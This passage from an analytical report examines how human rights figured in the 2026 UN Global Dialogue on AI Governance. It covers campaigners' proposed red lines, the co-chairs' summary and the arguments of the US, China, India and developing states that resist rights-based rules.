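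Supporters of these demands disagreed about binding rules. Globethics (2026) published a Latin American and Caribbean position that called for binding international instruments, ratification of the Council of Europe convention and a UN special rapporteur on AI and human rights. The convention is the first binding treaty on AI and is open to states outside Europe, but it largely lets each party choose how to deal with private companies. Jihoon Cha, South Korea's ambassador and one of the co-chairs for 2027, preferred a mix of regulation and voluntary measures. He told the session that his country's AI Basic Act obliges operators of high-impact systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. However, the version that parliament passed in December 2024 only required operators to make an effort to do so.

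They also differed on how much of the economy human rights should cover. The five coalitions wanted mandatory environmental and human rights assessments along the whole value chain, from mining minerals to labelling data. Research ICT Africa, a think tank, argued in the session that governance based on ethical or responsible AI is "structurally inadequate" because dominant companies shape it around conditions in rich countries.

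Universal Music Group's representative cited Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which protects authors' interests in their works, to argue that artists must control the use of their music in AI development. The article also supports poorer countries' claim to a share in the benefits of AI. A rule that made developers license every song and news article would help creators but make open models more expensive to build.

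### The argument for red lines

Campaigners base their case for red lines on General Assembly resolution 78/265, which the United States sponsored in March 2024, before its position changed. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, calling on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights.

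The argument is that states have accepted in principle that some systems should not be in use, and that human rights law provides the test for identifying them. On this argument, prohibiting a use that fails the test regardless of safeguards carries out what states have already agreed. If the risk is undue only because safeguards are missing, a moratorium fits better because it can end once they exist.

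This is a reasonable argument, but some campaigners overstate the text. Lampell and the five coalitions said that the resolution explicitly provides for prohibitions or moratoriums. The passage they rely on contains neither word, and it concerns the use of AI systems, not their development or sale. It also names no systems, and agreement becomes difficult when specific systems have to be named.

The coalitions therefore proposed a list, which they described as illustrative:

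- biometric mass surveillance
- social scoring that leads to detrimental treatment
- manipulative or deceptive design
- AI systems that enable lethal force
- AI targeting decisions without meaningful human control
- AI systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats

The two items on lethal force and targeting may fall outside the Dialogue's non-military mandate. Resolution 78/265 does not bring them into scope, because the Assembly limited it to non-military AI as well. The mandate would still cover an armed police robot and, arguably, a commercial chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen.

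In April, Global Partners Digital (2026) advised the Dialogue to focus on areas where consensus was already emerging, and counted red lines among them. In July, Global Partners Digital (2026) asked the co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcomes. Consensus seems more likely for some items than for others. For example, "manipulative design" could cover a good deal of ordinary advertising unless states define it narrowly.

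Biometric mass surveillance is probably the best case for a red line, and the four-part test for restricting a right shows how well that case holds up. A city might connect its cameras to face-matching software and compare every passer-by, day and night, with a list of wanted people. Legality is the easiest condition to meet, because parliament can pass a law on who may go on the list, who approves the list and how long the police keep the images. Catching violent offenders also meets the condition of a legitimate aim, but tracking government critics does not.

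Necessity is harder to show, because the police would have to demonstrate that ordinary detective work, or a few cameras in one place for a limited time, could not achieve nearly as much. On proportionality, suppose the cameras scan a million faces a day, 20 people on the list walk past, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 10,000. The police would get about 100 false alerts a day and at most 20 correct ones, so roughly five alerts in six would concern the wrong person. Better software would reduce these errors, but the state would still be checking a million people a day to find 20, and some people would still avoid a protest, a mosque or a clinic as a result.

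On this reasoning, permanent and indiscriminate scanning fails the test even with a good statute. A narrower use could pass, such as a judge letting the police search for an abducted child at one station for three hours, with software that immediately deletes every face that does not match. EU legislators took roughly this approach in the AI Act, which bans live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions that include such searches. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using face recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester, but it did not hold that every use of the technology is unlawful.

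The regional position that Globethics published goes further, calling for red lines "with no exception for purpose or actor". The best argument for this is that once the cameras and software are in place, a later government only has to extend the list of exceptions. But that is a prediction that governments will abuse the exceptions, and states that trust their own courts may well reject it. It also does not show that every exception violates human rights law.

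### The human rights session of 7 July

The session's thematic co-chairs were Linda Bonyo, who founded the African law and technology organisation Lawyers Hub, and Óscar López Águeda, Spain's minister for digital transformation. Türk spoke first. Ireland, Slovenia, Uruguay, Poland, Brazil and South Korea then spoke from the floor, according to the United Nations transcript. None asked for a common list of red lines. Several governments did describe prohibitions of their own. Brazil had just banned the creation of synthetic intimate images of real people, and the Dutch minister for the digital economy welcomed a ban on sexual deepfakes in EU law.

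Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights and a member of the Scientific Panel, presented the evidence in the Panel's preliminary report. She considered the evidence of violations "much more compelling than the evidence for human rights benefits" in many everyday settings, including homes, schools and workplaces. She still saw substantial promise in specialist fields, and the Panel also counts the failure to realise the benefits of AI as a risk to human rights. Part of the imbalance may be due to what researchers can measure, since a deepfake is easier to record than a slightly better lesson. Livingstone noted that direct harms are the easiest to document.

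Her strongest figures concerned children. In research across 11 countries of the Global South, up to one child per classroom reported that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit deepfakes of them. Child-safety tests of 32 AI models found consistent failures. Alvitta Ottley, another member of the Panel, said that evidence on how AI affects children is lacking, partly because of the ethical limits on studying them. Both statements can be true, because researchers have documented abuse and unsafe products, while the effects on learning and development will take years to study. The existing evidence is strong enough to justify action against deepfakes, but it is a much weaker basis for general rules on AI in classrooms.

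Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, criticised how AI companies carry out due diligence. She said that most do it after making the main design decisions, without involving the people affected, and mainly where the law requires it, which she said is primarily the EU. She said they then release the same system elsewhere with no equivalent process, which she called "a structural choice, not a capacity gap". A company that assesses a product for the EU can hardly claim that it does not know how to assess it for Pakistan. Dad also said that automated moderation fails in Urdu, Hindi and Bengali. Her foundation's helpline has recorded more than 23,000 cases of technology-facilitated abuse in ten years. These cases are good evidence of harm, but they do not show how many companies behave as she described.

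Dad wanted mandatory assessments of the effects on women and children before deployment, the same obligations in every market, and a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities change materially. A vice president of KT, a South Korean telecoms company, said that its executive safety board reviews AI products before release and that KT publishes the results. Problems arise when agents from several companies work together, because each company defines risk differently. He asked for a common standard based on the taxonomy from OHCHR's B-Tech project. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records that B-Tech and the business network BSR launched a workstream the next day on building due diligence into product design.

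Peggy Hicks of OHCHR also presented a survey of the audience. Respondents ranked clear legal obligations and red lines as the top priority for the next two years, followed by independent audits and testing, access to remedy, and stronger human oversight. Their main worries were accountability and the impact of AI on children. Hicks gave rankings but did not read out any figures. The respondents had chosen to attend a session on human rights, so the survey is weak evidence of what the Dialogue's participants as a whole wanted.

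The speakers were also not a representative group. Six of the organisations that spoke belong to the Global Digital Rights Coalition, as do Dad's foundation and Kakkar's centre, so some of the agreement in the room came from groups that had already coordinated their positions. Bonyo mentioned an AI worker who had been due to attend but could not get a visa. In their 2025 letter, the seven organisations had asked for Geneva instead of New York because they considered Geneva safer and more inclusive, but the 2027 meeting will be in New York.

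### What the co-chairs recorded

The co-chairs of the 2026 Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released their summary on 8 September. It is 18 pages long, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). In it, the co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The table compares the demands made in Geneva with these four areas.

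| Demand | Closest wording in the points of convergence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights law already applies to AI | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" | Softened, with no reference to law |
| Mandatory due diligence before deployment | Opportunities should be weighed against risks | Softened to a general principle |
| Red lines | None | Absent |
| Remedy with an accountable person | None | Absent |
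| Protection of children | "in particular protecting children from AI-related harms" | Adopted |
| Economic and environmental justice | Investment, cooperation and access to technology | Partly adopted, without labour or the environment |

The results cover only what López and Tammsaar presented as convergence. Elsewhere in the summary, they recorded calls from participants, such as those for more computing power that CADE mentions. Campaigners can cite a point of convergence in 2027 as something participants broadly shared, which makes it more useful to them than a recorded call.

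The summary's wording on human rights is weaker than what states had already accepted. In resolution 78/265, adopted in 2024, the General Assembly declared that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. López and Tammsaar wrote that respecting, protecting and promoting human rights must be "considered". Under that wording, a ministry could consider the right to privacy and still install surveillance cameras. The summary cannot replace the resolution, so a delegation that wants the stronger wording in 2027 should quote the resolution.

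The demand on children's rights fared best in the summary, probably because it was the easiest to accept. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and more than 120 signatories had backed a joint statement on children's rights before the meeting. But participants may have agreed on less than this suggests. Spain and Canada told the session about plans to restrict social media for children under 16, while Livingstone argued that restricting children would not solve the problem and pointed to their rights to information, education and expression. The co-chairs' point mentions only protection from harm, so it is closer to Spain and Canada's position than to Livingstone's.

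The five coalitions also complained that discussion of human rights was uneven across the thematic clusters. Some of this follows from the meeting's design, since a separate cluster on human rights draws interested speakers into one room, possibly while another session runs in parallel. The remarks that opened the third cluster, on safe and interoperable AI, also fit the complaint, though one speaker's introduction is weak evidence about a whole session. In the United Nations transcript, a speaker from the UN's intellectual property agency wanted cooperation grounded in "shared evidence, common understanding, and practical cooperation", whereas the coalitions wanted benchmarks for trustworthy AI grounded in human rights law.

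The points of convergence are better evidence for the complaint, at least about the outcome. Human rights appear only in the third point, which corresponds to the human rights cluster. The second point calls for investment in computing power, data and skills but sets no human rights conditions for it. A government could cite that point in New York when asking for help with a national data centre, and the point would not require the government to explain what the police may do with the data.

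## Which states resist, and on what grounds

Few governments openly oppose human rights language on AI. The best available count is the vote on General Assembly resolution 80/215, which covers human rights and digital technologies, including AI. The Assembly adopted it on 18 December 2025 by 174 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's voting table, *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026). The Assembly adopted the previous version without a vote in 2023, according to its record of *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023).

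The Swiss table does not name the three opponents. C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Expands Global Censorship* lists them as the United States, Argentina and Paraguay at the committee stage in November. C-Fam is a conservative campaign group that regards the resolution as a censorship programme, so its description of the text should be read with caution. But its figures of 169 in favour and 3 against match those in ISHR's *Joint civil society statement on outcomes of the UNGA 80 Third Committee*, which comes from organisations that welcomed the resolution. The two sources differ only on whether three or four states abstained.

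China, Russia and nearly all members of the Group of 77 were not among the three. But a government can vote for a resolution without wanting human rights law at the centre of AI governance. The United States objects to any UN authority over AI. China, Russia and India, in different ways, defend each state's freedom to decide. Many developing countries want technology, money and skills to come first.

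### The United States and the authority of the UN

Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The UN launched the Dialogue the next day without the United States, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In February 2026 Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI. He named the Dialogue among the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In the same month the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour.

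Kratsios argued in New Delhi that central control in the name of safety makes the use of AI for "tyrannical control" more likely. He also said that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. According to CSIS, the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that international bodies often promote burdensome regulation and are increasingly open to Chinese influence.

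This argument is strongest on who would write the rules. Each government has one vote in the General Assembly, including those that imprison their critics. If the Assembly had real power over AI, those governments would have a say in what chatbots may tell people in the United States.

But the Dialogue has no such power, because its results are not binding. Human rights law also mainly restricts governments, so anyone worried about tyrannical control has reason to want more human rights law. The United States could answer that non-binding texts gain force over time, because courts and regulators quote them and companies change their products worldwide. This does happen, but it gives the United States more reason to argue about the wording than to stay away.

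Kratsios mostly objects to the UN's authority, but the American objection to resolution 80/215 was broader. C-Fam quotes a US diplomat who criticised the resolution's "centralized globalized model" of AI regulation and its "broad undefined commitments to international frameworks". The diplomat also said that the resolution undermined free speech, since the US Constitution protects "even odious speech".

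The point about speech is a human rights argument, and it has some merit. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The United States ratified the Covenant with a reservation on this requirement to protect free speech. Governments use laws against disinformation to silence journalists, and automated moderation would let them do so faster. But this argument applies only to rules about content, so it is not a reason to oppose an impact assessment for a hiring tool, or a remedy for an asylum seeker whose interview a machine mistranslated.

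The US Mission to the UN went further in a long position paper issued in December 2025. *US Mission to the UN Takes Aim at Human Rights, Gender, Disarmament* (Acheson, 2026), a hostile commentary by a disarmament campaigner, lists the paper's positions. They include the claims that there is no such thing as a "human rights-based approach", that private actors have no obligations under international human rights law, and that no international body can impose centralised mandates on AI. The United States also does not support the term "right to privacy".

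The US position on private actors is close to the standard view, which the UN Guiding Principles also reflect. Its position on privacy is harder to defend, because Article 17 of the Covenant, which binds the United States, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Most of the human rights case against AI surveillance depends on that article. By the end of 2025, then, the United States was objecting to the content of human rights language as well as to the UN's authority.

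The U.S. vote against 80/215 is weaker evidence of this than it looks. In *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025), the U.S. Mission to the UN explains that the United States refused to negotiate many resolutions and voted against them because it considered the exercise performative, and that these votes "did not signal an argument over the merits of certain noble causes". According to ISHR, the United States also called for votes on resolutions about torture, children's rights and youth. Because it voted against so many human rights texts at once, the United States was not singling out AI, although its diplomat did give reasons specific to 80/215.

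All this is a sharp change from March 2024, when the United States sponsored resolution 78/265. CSIS adds that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles (2019) and helped found the Global Partnership on AI (2020). However, a month after the Assembly adopted 78/265, *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reported on a confidential US paper that questioned the need for new UN institutions. The Biden administration wanted human rights language without new UN bodies, whereas the second Trump administration opposes both.

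### Sovereignty and state control

China supports the Dialogue. At the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for norms and standards based on international consensus and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS takes as a reference to US export controls. China also said that AI governance must not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

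This does not oppose human rights, but if norms require consensus, every government can block those that would constrain it. China has also kept its distance from some of the Human Rights Council's work on technology. It left the consensus on resolution 53/29 in 2023, and in 2025 it explained its position before the Council adopted resolution 59/11, according to UN Web TV's *31st Meeting* (2025). An explanation of position can be supportive or critical, so the 2025 statement is only weak evidence of distance.

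China is more comfortable with rights that support claims to goods and technology. At the same meeting, the Council voted 32 to 0, with 15 abstentions, to adopt a resolution that China had co-sponsored on access to medicines as part of the right to health. A similar resolution on access to AI would probably suit China much better than one on surveillance.

In spring 2025, Russia, with China's backing, proposed amendments to a Council draft on protecting human rights defenders in the digital age. Russia had no seat on the Council at the time, but states without a seat can still propose amendments. The Council nevertheless adopted the text, resolution 58/23, without a vote, so the record of the final adoption does not show the dispute.

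India gave one of the more careful defences of national discretion while voting for the draft of resolution 80/215. In its *Explanation of Position on the resolution "Promotion and protection of human rights* (2025), India's Permanent Mission objected to the draft's unequivocal condemnation of internet shutdowns. It argued that laws have to fit regional, social and national security realities, and that UN bodies should not overlook national legislation when they prescribe good practices. India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 allows the government to suspend networks in public emergencies, in response to threats to the country's sovereignty or defence, and to maintain public order. Suspension orders must be in writing, specify the area and duration, and undergo review within 24 hours.

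This is a serious argument because officials who face a riot know things that diplomats in New York do not, and human rights law already allows for that. Public order is a legitimate aim under the Covenant, which India joined in 1979, and a written order for one district and two days is easier to justify than an open-ended one. The shutdown must still be necessary and proportionate. It stops ambulance calls and payments to shopkeepers as well as false rumours, and national law cannot settle whether that is proportionate, because the treaty applies to the law too. The same reasoning would apply if a government used AI to block messages automatically during a protest.

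Another reply to the sovereignty objection is that states exercised their sovereignty when they accepted these limits by ratifying the treaties. This argument works well against India and Russia, which are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but less well against China, which has signed the Covenant without ratifying it. Critics of Chinese surveillance therefore have to rely on customary law and on the treaties China has ratified, such as those on children's rights and racial discrimination.

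India resists on some points, but it made two of the same requests as campaigners in Geneva. It complained that the resolution neither stressed the accountability of technology companies nor mentioned data protection, despite India's suggestions.

A milder concern with sovereignty is widespread. According to CSIS, many governments stressed states' right to shape the Scientific Panel, while many Western states preferred independent experts chosen on merit. Developing countries have good reason to fear that a panel chosen only on reputation would come mostly from rich universities. But greater government control over the choice makes it harder for a panel to report on what those governments do with AI.

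### Development first

The Group of 77 and China told the negotiators in June 2025 that they could not support the draft of resolution 79/325. Global Partners Digital reports that the group wanted institutional arrangements that prioritized helping developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. The group also insisted on the primacy of member states, which left little room for other participants. Global Partners Digital was campaigning for a larger role for civil society, so it may have stressed the part of the position it disliked most.

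The bloc's later statements fit this account. According to CSIS, Iraq spoke for the group at the launch in September 2025 and asked the Dialogue to take meaningful steps to address disparities in AI infrastructure, technical capacity and skills. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that AI governance requires states to carry out their existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress.

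The case for this order of priorities is practical. A duty to assess AI systems achieves little if the regulator has four employees, none of whom can examine a foreign model. If rich countries write strict conditions and provide no money, poor countries pay for compliance while the industry stays in rich ones. A health ministry may also reasonably ask why it should wait for a perfect legal framework before using a diagnostic tool that European hospitals already have.

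This argument is about sequence and money, and most of the states that make it also vote for human rights texts. Only 19 of the UN's 193 members did not vote for resolution 80/215, so well over 100 of the Group of 77's 134 members must have voted for it. The Maldives and South Africa, both members of the bloc, were in the core group behind the resolution, according to ISHR.

Supporters of a human rights approach reply that access, education and health are themselves rights issues. According to the United Nations transcript of the Geneva session, Türk argued that every country contributes to AI through data, minerals, labour or markets, so all should have a meaningful stake in shaping it and benefiting from it. He wanted investment in AI to go towards health, education and social protection. Franco Giandana Gigena of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, said that people need agency even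 more than access. For example, a country that accepts a free identity system from a foreign company gains access, but it gains little agency if the company keeps the data and no local court can examine the software.

How convincing this argument is to a poor country depends on whether the states making it will also pay. On the day the Assembly adopted 80/215, it also passed a resolution on the right to development by 127 votes to 23, with 32 abstentions. The Swiss FDFA records that Switzerland voted for 80/215, the digital resolution, and against the development one. The totals imply that at least 47 states voted for the digital resolution but not for the development one. The United States holds that no right to development exists.

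It is reasonable to doubt that right, because it is unclear who owes what to whom, and a government could claim it against other states while neglecting its own citizens. But some states that ask for AI governance based on human rights are plainly selective about which rights they mean, and developing countries are entitled to point this out. Supporters of rights-based governance would have a stronger case if they offered to fund computing power as well as regulators, courts and data protection authorities.

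### Absence, procedure and wording

Resistance can affect the Dialogue without any state voting against human rights. The Assembly and the Council adopted resolutions 79/325 and 59/11 without a vote, so there are no recorded votes to examine. In the human rights session in Geneva, the governments that spoke from the floor were broadly supportive, but the United States, China and Russia did not speak from the floor.

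A state's silence is poor evidence of what it wanted. According to the United Nations transcript, speakers had to register in advance, governments alternated with other participants, and Peggy Hicks of OHCHR warned that there would not be time for everyone. South Africa's deputy minister was not in the room when the chairs called on him or her, but this does not suggest that South Africa opposes human rights in AI governance, since it had helped to lead resolution 80/215 a few months earlier.

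The effects of the US absence are easier to judge than the motives. Microsoft and Meta took part in the launch of the Dialogue in 2025, although the US government stayed away. Companies can explain their practices there, but only a government can make a shared understanding legally binding, and for many of the leading developers that is the US government. Acheson notes that the United States also did not pay its contribution to the UN's regular budget in 2025. Whatever the reason, a cash shortage at the UN also affects OHCHR's work on AI.

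States can also resist through procedure. A state that calls for a vote on a text that used to pass by consensus will usually lose, but the vote takes away some of the text's value as common ground. A delegation that quotes 80/215 at the 2027 Dialogue can expect others to reply that not all states agreed to it. The Dialogue's planned "common understandings" are more vulnerable to resistance, because states have to agree on them. If the co-chairs seek consensus, a few determined delegations could get weaker wording in exchange for letting the text through.

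Disputes over wording can also be invisible in the final vote. In the same committee that autumn, Egypt, on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, tried to remove a reference to sexual orientation and gender identity from a resolution on the rights of people with disabilities. The amendment failed by 74 votes to 70, ISHR reports. The Assembly then adopted the whole resolution by 176 votes to 2. Many of the 174 governments that voted for resolution 80/215 could likewise have preferred to delete the passage on internet shutdowns or the one on exports of surveillance technology.
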